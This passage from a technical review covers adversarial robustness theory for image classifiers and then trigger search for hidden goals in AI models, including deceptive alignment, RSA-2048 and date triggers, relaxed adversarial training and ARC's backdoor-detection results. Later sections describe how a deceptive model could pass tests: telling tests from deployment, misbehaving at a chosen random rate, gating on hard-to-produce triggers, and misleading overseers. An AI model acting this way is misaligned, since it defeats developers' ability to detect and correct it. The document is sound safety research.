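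The theorem also applies to this design, because the router sees only the altered image. In the artificial task, the router could not tell which expert to use. On photographs it may often be able to, but an attacker can also try to make it send an image to the wrong expert. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude points on the path whose accuracy is very low under any of the norms. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a network of the same basic design trained only on ℓ∞ noise kept 23.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a weaker attack. If the two experiments are comparable, a gap of up to about five points remains.

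Conflicts during training become more common as the list of attacks grows, but not all of them resemble the conflict in the theorem. In the experiment with 21 attacks in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, training on semantic attacks reduced resistance to norm-bounded noise, but training on that noise raised resistance to most semantic attacks. If a model could not resist both kinds of attack, improving its resistance to either should eventually reduce its resistance to the other. Training on altered pixels even lowered accuracy under that same attack, which a trade-off between attacks cannot explain. The paper attributes much of the damage to updates that move the weights too far in one direction, and its method chooses a new attack at each step to limit this.

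Training on several norms also gives limited protection against attacks not used in training. Jiang and Singh tested larger networks on six such attacks, including fog, snow and warping, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all six. The network trained on ℓ∞ noise alone scored 19.1%, MAX scored 24.4% and their own method scored 26.1%.

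## What high-dimensional geometry explains and what it leaves out

A small colour photograph is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and two arguments trace adversarial examples to the geometry of such spaces. The first relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny, including the set of inputs that a model gets wrong. The second concerns codimension. If photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, training examples leave a model's behaviour unconstrained in the many directions that lead off the surface. Both arguments explain why errors lie close to ordinary inputs, but they do not by themselves explain why training against one attack does not help against another.

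### Why errors are close on a sphere

Each coordinate of a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. For n = 500, the standard deviation is about 0.045, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, wherever the poles are.

If a model gets 1% of the surface wrong, the errors are furthest from the average point when they form a round cap at one pole. In three dimensions, this cap ends about 11 degrees from the pole, and the average point is 79 degrees away from it. In 500 dimensions, the cap must extend to within 6 degrees of the equator to hold 1% of the surface. The average point is only about 0.10 from an error, although two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart.

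Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that this limit applies to any model. Approximately,

average ℓ2 distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where p is the model's accuracy and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies (2.33 for 99%). Better accuracy helps only slowly. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate must fall from 1% to about one in 600,000.

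Gilmer and colleagues tested the theory on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3, training networks to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained 60 networks of three designs in 500 dimensions. The average distance to the nearest error was always close to the largest that the theorem allows for the network's error rate. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

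The theorem does not apply to a model that makes no errors. A simple network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points and had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million points, the same network learned a boundary that was wrong along most of the 500 axes, although its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion.

### A separate limit for each norm

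Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the argument to models that make no errors on unaltered inputs. They count an input as vulnerable if a small enough change moves it into another class. Their results cover the unit cube, where each of an image's n numbers lies between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, their inequality implies that the share of the class that is misclassified or vulnerable is at least

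1 − U · [1 − Φ(z)]

where U is the highest density of the class, relative to an even spread over the whole cube, and Φ is the normal distribution function. For an attack limit ε, z is √(2π) · ε in both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm, and √(2π/n) · ε in the ℓ1 norm.

Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so U = 2. The table gives the percentage of images that an attacker can push across the boundary, with n = 3,072 and the usual CIFAR-10 limits. In the last two columns, the cube is divided by whether a single number is above 0.5 or by whether the average of all the numbers is.

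| Attack limit | Any division, at least | Division by one number | Division by the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 12 | 41 | 100 | 55 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 79 | 100 | 92 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 6 | 6 | 100 |

The guarantee is strong for ℓ2 attacks but nearly vacuous for ℓ∞ attacks. Shafahi and colleagues noticed this weakness and found that a tighter proof could not remove it, because some sets do grow that slowly in the ℓ∞ norm, such as the set of inputs with one coordinate below a fixed threshold.

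A classifier that splits the cube into classes according to one number resists the ℓ∞ attack on 94% of images but resists the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on none. Any perfect classifier for that task has the same boundary, so ℓ1 or ℓ2 training could not help without causing errors on unaltered images. The apparent failure of robustness to transfer therefore comes from the task itself, not from a coverage failure or a robustness trade-off.

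Concentration limits robustness in each norm, but it does not force a model to choose between norms. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) identifies the error regions that minimize adversarial risk when data follow a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the optimal region is a half-space defined by a threshold on a single coordinate. Against ℓ2 attacks, every half-space of the same probability is optimal, including that one. If 5% of inputs are errors and the attack limit equals the standard deviation, the minimum adversarial risk is 26% in either norm. One model can reach both limits at once in this case, so concentration does not explain why training in one norm fails in the other.

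### Directions that lead off the data

If every pixel in an image takes a random value, the result is almost always noise. Researchers therefore often assume that photographs lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, trace vulnerability to the codimension, d − k, where d is the dimension of the whole space and k is the dimension of the surface.

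To classify the data correctly, a model only has to be right on the surface where the data lie, but to resist attacks of size ε it has to be right everywhere within ε of that surface, in a "tube" that has all d dimensions. Adversarial training covers a ball around each training example, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that these balls may fill very little of the tube.

Suppose the training examples form a grid on a flat ten-dimensional surface, dense enough that every point of the surface is within ε of an example. By the bound, the ℓ2 balls of radius ε around the examples fill at most 99% of the tube (the region within ε of the surface) in a space of 20 dimensions, and at most about four trillionths of it in 3,072 dimensions.

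The uncovered volume is not a direct measure of error, because a trained model does not behave arbitrarily between its examples. The number of examples needed also depends on the learning method. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can be right throughout the tube with far fewer examples than a method that is guaranteed to be right only inside the balls. For two parallel flat surfaces, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that the second method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples, or 32 times as many for k = 10.

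So far this reasoning concerns the sample generalization gap, where the images are new but the attack is the same. It also suggests why robustness may not carry over between norms. For CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ ball of size 8/255 extends to an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 from the original image at its corners, but only 0.03 along the axis of a single pixel value. An ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 0.5 can move 0.5 in any direction. A network with perfect ℓ∞ robustness could have its decision boundary 0.04 away along that axis, within the attacker's reach. If the axis leads off the surface, there may be no training example nearby to push the boundary back. This would be a coverage failure, since training on ℓ2 changes would supply the missing examples.

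The explanation fits rotation less well. A slightly tilted photograph is still a plausible photograph, so rotation moves an image roughly along the surface of possible photographs. A classifier that fails on tilted photographs may have been trained on too few of them.

### The best boundaries for ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also compare two norms, again on concentric spheres. For each norm, they define a "decision axis", the set of points equally far from both classes, and treat it as the ideal boundary. For ℓ2, it is the sphere halfway between the two classes. If their radii are 1 and 1.3, the decision axis has radius 1.15 and is 0.15 from the inner sphere everywhere.

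The ℓ∞ boundary has a different shape. To find a point on it, take the pole of the inner sphere, at (0, …, 0, r₁), and rest a cube with sides of length 2Δ on it. The centre of the cube is at (0, …, 0, r₁ + Δ) and one of its upper corners is at (Δ, …, Δ, r₁ + 2Δ). Enlarge the cube until its upper corners touch the outer sphere, whose radius is r₂. The centre is then at the same ℓ∞ distance Δ from both spheres, so it lies on the boundary. The corner's distance from the origin gives

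(d − 1)Δ² + (r₁ + 2Δ)² = r₂²

Δ = [ −2r₁ + √( r₁² + 3r₂² + d(r₂² − r₁²) ) ] / (d + 3)

The centre is directly above the pole, so Δ is also its ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere. With radii 1 and 1.3:

| Dimensions | ℓ2 distance from inner sphere to ℓ2 boundary | ℓ∞ boundary comes within |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| 3,072 | 0.15 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.008 |

A cube's corners stick out further as dimensions increase, so a smaller cube reaches the outer sphere. In 10,000 dimensions, a model that learned the ℓ∞ boundary would fail under an ℓ2 change about one eighteenth as large as the halfway sphere withstands. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on such spheres with a method that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness, and the networks' ℓ2 robustness fell as the dimension rose.

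Unlike concentration, this theorem bears on transfer. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use it to dispute Schott and colleagues' remark that the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network "overfits" to the ℓ∞ norm. They argue that the network did what it was trained to do, and that there was no reason to expect it to resist ℓ2 attacks equally well.

The spheres do not support their further conclusion that, in general, no single boundary can be the most robust in every norm. If robustness is the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary, as they define it, the sphere halfway between the two is the best boundary in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. A point can move from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing every coordinate by 0.3/√d, so no boundary can stay more than 0.15/√d from both spheres in the ℓ∞ norm. The halfway sphere achieves this distance because reaching it takes an ℓ2 change of at least 0.15,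 which must alter some coordinate by at least 0.15/√d.

The example therefore shows a coverage failure. Training for ℓ∞ robustness can produce a boundary with poor ℓ2 robustness, even though another boundary does well in both norms. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on mutually exclusive perturbations is stronger because it shows that no classifier can do well against both of its perturbation types, but it holds for a different artificial task.

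### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

The concentration theorems require a class to be spread out. In the formula for the cube, a large enough density U makes the guaranteed share of vulnerable images negative, so the theorem no longer limits robustness. Photographs do not fill the cube evenly, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, so b = 2 turns a 28 × 28 image into a 56 × 56 one with four times as many dimensions. They prove that this doubles the ℓ2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier. It also doubles the ℓ2 norm of the image, so the enlarged digits are neither harder nor easier to defend. Ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the larger digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the predicted doubling,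 so the extra weakness of the ordinary networks came from their training.

The number of dimensions also fails to explain why robustness differs between datasets. The enlarged digits have 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, but networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class, which spreads the class out and lowers U. They say the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the size of the attack and the norm.

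Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such data "concentrated", but "localized" is clearer, because concentration of measure is a different property that works against robustness. Localization alone is not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, since two classes might occupy the same small region. If the classes are localized in regions that are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

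In one example, class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P on the sphere and becomes denser towards P, so that its points are equally likely to be at any distance up to 0.1. Class 2 fills the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class 1 has no upper limit, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues for spheres guarantees nothing here. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes. An attacker who can move points by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of class 1 across the cut, however many dimensions there are. In high dimensions, almost all of class 2 is too far from the cut for the attacker to move it across.

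Pal and colleagues also note that human vision is robust to small ℓ2 changes in a picture, which, by their theorem, implies that natural images must be localized. This is a good reason to doubt that concentration makes adversarial examples unavoidable on natural images, but it does not show whether current training methods can find a robust classifier.

### Measuring the limit on image datasets

Researchers can estimate how robust a classifier can be given the concentration of measure in a real dataset. They fix an error rate, such as 5%, and look for a set that contains that share of the images and grows least when they add every image within the attack limit. The share of images in the enlarged set is the lowest adversarial risk that a classifier with that error rate could have.

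*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for measuring concentration and found that, in most settings, the best trained models were much less robust than concentration allows. For CIFAR-10, with a 5% error rate and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, it estimated the lowest possible risk at 18.1%. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces and lowered the estimate to 6.3%. For MNIST, with a 1% error rate and a limit of 0.3, they lowered it from 7.2% to 1.8%. Even these figures may be too high, because a set of some other shape might grow less.

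For comparison, the large ℓ∞-trained network in Croce and Hein's experiments failed on 34.4% of CIFAR-10 images at the same limit. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are weak on these datasets.

The position of the errors seems to matter more than their number. Gilmer and colleagues cut a half-space along the direction in which MNIST digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. A half-space cut along a direction with little variation contained just 0.01% of the digits but was only 0.084 away on average. Ilyas and colleagues' analysis of normally distributed classes also found the greatest vulnerability in directions where the data vary little.

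These estimates show that a robust classifier could exist, but they do not show that anyone could train it. The hypothetical classifier gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen set, which assumes knowledge of every image's true label. The method also scores the classifier on an altered image using that image's true label rather than the original's, so it ignores cases where a small change really moves an image from one class to another.

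Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, object that the best set may be one where no sensible classifier would make its mistakes. With two normally distributed classes, it is a half-space far from the border between them, where the correct label is obvious. They therefore consider only sets of images whose labels are uncertain. For one image,

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who choose the assigned label) + (largest share for any other label)

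If 90% of people call a picture a cat, 10% call it a dog and the dataset's label is "cat", the uncertainty is 0.2. It is 1 when another label is as popular as the dataset's label, and can reach 2 when the dataset's label is wrong. Zhang and Evans used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with labels from many people, and found that leading models made most of their errors on images with high uncertainty.

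This restriction made the estimated limit on robustness much lower and closer to what the best models achieve against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Zhang and Evans suggest that ambiguous images may explain more of the remaining vulnerability than concentration does. But they set the required uncertainty to roughly match the errors of current models. Their estimate therefore applies to classifiers that make similar mistakes, and a model that handled ambiguous images better could exceed it.

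### What happens as images get larger

Most of these measurements used very small images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) studied the same images at several sizes. The images came from three tasks: recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and telling which AI system generated a picture.

They first asked whether the classes are localized. For each class, they computed the volume V of a box that contains all its images and is aligned with the directions in which the images vary. They then calculated λ = −ln(V)/n, where n is the number of dimensions. If λ is positive and constant, the volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially. The figures are rough because the researchers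 had to produce at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise editing a much smaller number of originals.

With λ = 0.80, for example, the theorem for the cube would guarantee adversarial examples only if the attacker could change a typical pixel value by at least about half of its range. Real attacks succeed with changes of a few per cent or less.

If only localization mattered, larger images might be easier to defend. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four image sizes and four kinds of training or defence, and measured the smallest ℓ2 changes that fooled them. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The typical change is the root mean square change over all pixel values, as a percentage of their range.

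| Task | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 | Total ℓ2 size, 64 × 64 | Total ℓ2 size, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 2.6 | 0.66 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 1.8 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Larger images needed much fainter changes. Mean squared error, the measure the researchers use, fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for image generators. The total ℓ2 size of the change rose, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 that the theorem on enlarged digits would give. Larger images are therefore easier to attack by mean squared error but harder by total ℓ2 size, and mean squared error is the better guide to what a person would notice.

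Geometry does not force this decline. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to the network trained on 64 × 64 images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared error, so an attacker would need changes at least as strong as those needed at 64 × 64. If the averaged images look enough like the small images that network was trained on, the typical change needed for seeds would be about 2.6%, while the best network trained at 256 × 256 failed at 0.9%. A more robust classifier for the larger images was therefore available, but training did not produce it.

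Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine the cause of the decline. It could be how the geometry interacts with real data, or the design of neural networks. Fine detail may contribute, since the decline was steepest for identifying image generators, a task that depends on faint cues. All their attacks used the ℓ2 norm, so it is also unknown whether the gap between norms widens as photographs get larger, as it does between the ideal boundaries on the two spheres.

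## Searching for inputs that trigger a hidden goal

An attack on an image classifier starts from a picture and makes a limited change to it. A developer looking for a hidden goal has no such starting point, because the input that triggers the goal could be any text, image or situation, and it need not resemble anything in the training data.

A hidden goal is one that a model did not act on in training. A trigger is an input, or a property of inputs, that makes the model act on that goal. Trigger search is any procedure that looks for triggers so that developers can detect the behaviour or train it away.

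The search also needs a standard for bad behaviour. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses Paul Christiano's notion of acceptable behaviour, which has to meet two requirements. Developers can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behaviour should not make training much harder. Ordinary mistakes are acceptable, so a translation program may get a word wrong, but it may not secretly copy itself to another computer.

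### Wrong goals and concealed goals

A model can have a hidden goal without concealing it. Suppose a robot is trained to drive to its charging station, which is always under a green lamp during training. The robot may have learned to drive to green lamps instead. If the lamp were somewhere else, the robot would drive just as skilfully to the wrong place, so a tester can find the error by moving the lamp. Hubinger describes these as cases where a model's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

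A deceptive model is harder to test. It has learned enough about its training to behave as the developers intend, which keeps training from changing its goal. It therefore has a reason to look for signs that distinguish real use from tests, and to misbehave only when it finds them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warns both of models that act deceptively to get more reward and of models whose misaligned goals generalize beyond training.

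Hubinger adds a case in which testing would find nothing wrong because the model is not yet deceptive. The model may behave well only because it has not worked out that deception would serve its goal. More time to think, or new information about its situation, could trigger the deception.

### The search as a threat model

In the terms used for images, the source S is the set of inputs that developers search, and the target T is the set of inputs the model receives in deployment. If S contains T and the search would find any trigger in S, finding none guarantees acceptable behaviour in deployment. Otherwise, the model can still fail because a trigger lies outside S or because the search missed one inside S.

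The comparison with images is not exact. Adversarial risk is an average over inputs, but a model might cause a catastrophe by acting on a hidden goal just once, so a dangerous model can still have a low average risk. An attacker could also supply a trigger deliberately, but ordinary use may produce one by chance, so it matters how common triggers are.

Hubinger calculates the risk for a simple model that misbehaves at random, with the same small probability on every input. If all probabilities seemed equally likely beforehand and the model has behaved acceptably on n test inputs, the chance of at least one unacceptable act on m further inputs is

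m / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without an unacceptable act, the chance of one is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs, 50% over the next million and 99% over the next hundred million. If serious harm requires two such acts, its chance is roughly the square of this figure, so 1% becomes 0.01%.

Almost the same formula holds for a deceptive model that cannot tell tests from deployment. Such a model can still misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of passing every test. If it chooses the rate that maximizes its chance of passing every test and then misbehaving at least once in deployment, its chance of misbehaving after it passes is m / (m + n). Large-scale testing therefore limits what even a deceptive model can do, as long as test inputs and real ones come from the same distribution and look the same to the model. If the model can tell them apart, passing even a million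 tests may be no evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

### Training against an adversary

Christiano proposed training a second system, the adversary, to find inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, then penalizing the model for that behaviour. This is the same min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues solve for images, except that the inner search covers an open-ended range of situations instead of small changes to a photograph.

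In an image attack, candidates are easy to produce because any change within the limit is allowed, but finding one that works is hard. An adversary looking for a hidden goal, however, may know exactly what kind of input would trigger it and still be unable to produce one.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Christiano's example of such an input relies on RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that RSA Laboratories published for a factoring contest. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding the pair is far harder. For a small number like 8,051, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds, while finding 83 by trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions.

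Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two factors of RSA-2048. The model can check for this trigger with one multiplication, but an adversary searching for it would have to factor the number. Reading the model's weights would not help, because they contain the condition but not the factors, and random guessing would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. The model would therefore pass every test. If somebody later published the factors, the model could receive them as input in a news article and start to act on its hidden goal.

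The example still works in December 2026, although several smaller numbers from the same contest were factored during the year. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, listed these figures on 1 December. A GPU-year is one year of work by one graphics processor. The last two rows are extrapolations.

| Number | Bits | Status | GPU-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-260 | 862 | Factored in September 2026 | 13.5 |
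| RSA-896 | 896 | Factored in September 2026 | 30 |
| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | Not factored | About 900 |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | Not factored | About a trillion |

A third number, RSA-270, followed in November. It has 895 bits, so it did not extend the record.

Weis (2026) used the AI model Claude to factor RSA-896 and published both factors in *RSA-896*. If those factors were the trigger for a model's hidden goal, a tester could now copy them into a prompt. Before September, the tester would have needed about 30 GPU-years to find them, which a large AI company can afford. Such a company may also be able to factor RSA-1024.

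Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, so the example depends on what people and machines can currently do. On 2 December US security agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and that the accompanying guidance contained no claim that anyone had broken the algorithms it listed. A day later, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

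### Dates, proofs and other conditions

RSA-2048 is an extreme example of a condition that is easier to check than to bring about. Any such condition gives the model an advantage over the tester. Hubinger gives the date as a more ordinary example. Web text often reveals when it was written, so a model trained on it could behave well until its input shows that the year is 2030.

How hard this trigger is to produce depends on what the model accepts as evidence. If the characters "2030" are enough, which is roughly how researchers have planted date triggers in experiments, a tester can type them. A more careful model might require a consistent record of the years leading up to 2030. The tester would then have to invent several years of news without contradictions or other signs of fabrication, whereas in 2030 the real record would be readily available.

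With RSA-2048, the adversary knows that a trigger exists, because the number has factors. Hubinger also considers conditions that might be impossible to meet. His 2019 example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. At the time nobody knew whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not have shown that any input would activate a model with that trigger.

A model could use its overseers' standards as the condition for acting on its hidden goal. Hubinger describes a model that acts on its goal only when it predicts that its overseer would find the action acceptable. Such a model would pass the overseer's test more reliably as it came to understand the test better.

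### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Christiano's answer to the RSA-2048 problem was to give the adversary the easier task of describing an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", rather than producing one. This description is called a pseudo-input. An overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described, and training penalizes the model if so. Hubinger calls this relaxed adversarial training.

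Christiano sets two conditions for the approach to work. It must still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if a model would behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

The conditions conflict because a broader range of descriptions makes the adversary's task easier but also requires the model to behave safely in stranger situations. Christiano therefore limits which descriptions count. He allows "an input that contains X" but excludes a description of whatever inputs would make the model want to kill everyone, because no amount of training could make a model safe in a situation defined as one where it is unsafe.

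Hubinger replaces this strict limit with probabilities. If α is a description, the chance that the model M behaves unacceptably on an input from deployment is approximately

max over α of P(α) · P(M behaves unacceptably | α)

The product is the probability that an input fits the description and also makes the model misbehave. It cannot exceed the total probability of misbehaviour, and it equals that total if one description covers every failure. Suppose the factors of RSA-2048 become public and then appear in one input in a billion. If the model always misbehaves on those inputs, the product is one in a billion, or about ten failures in ten billion inputs. Far-fetched descriptions have a small product because few real inputs fit them, so the developer no longer needs a rule to exclude them.

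Relaxing the adversary's task moves the difficulty from finding inputs to estimating the second probability. Nobody can measure that probability by running the model, since that would take an input containing the factors of RSA-2048. The overseer has to work it out from the model's internals, perhaps by finding the part that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. An adversary could even offer the useless description "an input on which the model behaves unacceptably", which would leave the entire problem to the overseer.

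Hubinger's overseer is a more capable version of the model, such as a person who can consult the model while investigating it. A deceptive model could mislead that person, so Hubinger suggests using an earlier version that the developers already trust to oversee the current one. The scheme only has to handle deceptive models that training could reach while the checks are running.

Uncertainty works in the overseer's favour at first. An opaque model fails the check by default, since the overseer cannot rule out a bad reaction to the factors. But a good model fails too unless it can demonstrate that it is safe. Hubinger considers this the most critical requirement: there must be a model that performs well, behaves acceptably and is transparent enough for the overseer to verify it, and training must be able to find it. He concludes that without some such method of transparency the approach has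 little chance of working. (A related method, latent adversarial training, alters a model's internal activations directly, so that nobody has to produce or describe the input.)

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a trigger in advance might still recognise it when it is used. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied this possibility with backdoors, which are triggers and behaviours that someone deliberately plants in a model. The planted trigger represents the worst that training might produce by accident. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, by Hilton, Christiano and colleagues, proves the results, and Hilton (2024) presents them in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*.

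The paper defines a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, which gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with f on all but a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

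In earlier work, the defender usually had only the model and had to determine whether it contained a backdoor. Here the defender also sees the input, so they can detect the backdoor without factoring a huge number. They only have to notice, when an input arrives, that the model's answer to it is abnormal.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win by relearning the function from the model's outputs. The defender labels many random inputs with the model, finds every allowed function that fits those labels, and takes a vote among these functions on the suspicious input. If the model's output differs from the result of the vote, the defender reports a backdoor.

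How well this works depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000, the backdoor affects one input in ten million, and the defender labels 100,000 inputs. The chance that the backdoor affects any of those labels is at most 1%, so the labels almost certainly match the ordinary function. The vote's error rate on a new input is on the order of 1,000 / 100,000, or 1%. The defender therefore usually gets the right answer in both cases.

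The method needs ε to be much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension. Otherwise, an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor perfectly. For example, a model might be a table of random yes-or-no answers to 1,000 equally common questions. Changing one answer affects one input in a thousand and produces another random table. No defender can do better than guess, because the other 999 answers don't indicate what the changed one should have been. A defender can detect a backdoor only if the model's ordinary behaviour is regular enough to predict.

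The theorem restricts the attacker to a trigger drawn at random from ordinary inputs. This restriction is important because a deceptive model could have a trigger that is not drawn this way, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Labels on ordinary text might not determine how an honest model should respond to those factors, so the theorem does not guarantee that a defender would recognise the trigger.

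### Defenders with limited computing power

Voting over every function that fits the labels would take far too long for a neural network, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also study defenders that must finish in a reasonable time (formally, one that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size). If an efficient method can learn a class of functions from examples, the same strategy still works. The defender learns the function again and compares the two versions' answers.

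Some classes of functions are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any given endpoint that takes 20 questions. A random input to a tree with 1,000 endpoints therefore needs 20 or more questions at most about 0.1% of the time.

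Suppose a backdoored tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Any input that gives the same answers as the trigger to both trees' questions also has its output changed. For such inputs to be this rare, the two trees together must ask at least 40 questions on the trigger. The original tree very probably asks fewer than 20 of them, in which case the backdoored tree asks more than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 questions or more, without learning the tree or knowing the trigger.

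The attacker wins for general programs of reasonable size if code can be scrambled so that no efficient observer learns more from it than from the program's inputs and outputs, an assumption most cryptographers accept. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can detect.

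These theorems are about what a skilled attacker could do on purpose, and they don't imply that ordinary training hides goals equally well. The attacker's strategy in ARC's game also relies on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could win. Hilton concludes from this that developers should examine the training data and watch the model during training, when a backdoor first appears, instead of only inspecting the finished model.

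### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of the group's researchers, describes a plan that would not require finding inputs that trigger failure. ARC wants to estimate from a model's weights how often it would fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when thirty independent features are all present, and each feature occurs in half of all inputs. The failure rate is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A million random tests would have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who understood the mechanism could calculate the rate by multiplying the thirty probabilities together. An estimator that used the mechanism in this way could supply the probabilities that relaxed adversarial training needs for situations nobody can produce.

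The calculation goes wrong if the features are linked in a way the estimator ignores. If all thirty always occurred together, the true failure rate would be one half. ARC therefore plans to record such links as training adds them to the weights and pass them to the estimator. It also intends this to handle scrambled weights, from which an efficient observer could not recover the structure after training.

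ARC already has part of the mathematics, an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of neural network on normally distributed inputs more efficiently than running the network on random samples. The algorithm is accurate on average over random weights, but trained weights are far from random. To handle trained networks, ARC would need to use the structure that training creates to improve the estimates, and the researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

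## Whether the three explanations apply to trigger searches

All three explanations for narrow robustness come from research on image classifiers, which fail by misreading a picture. A model that acts on a hidden goal, however, may understand its input correctly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points out that an adversarial example can be thought of as a backdoor trigger, but that an image attacker needs an altered input that resembles the original, while someone planting a backdoor needs an altered model that behaves like the original. Little published work takes the comparison further, so applying the explanations to trigger searches relies mostly on inference from their premises.

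### Features that training never rewarded

Non-robust features survive ordinary training because they predict the label, which a trigger that never occurs in training cannot do. Let f(x) be 1 if an input contains the factors of RSA-2048 and 0 otherwise. f is 0 on every training input, so it predicts nothing. It also doesn't meet the definition of a feature used by Ilyas and colleagues, who scale each feature to a variance of 1, because a constant has no variance. In a linear model, the training update to the weight on f is proportional to f(x), so training leaves that weight unchanged. These definitions imply that the feature account cannot explain why a model would react to such a trigger.

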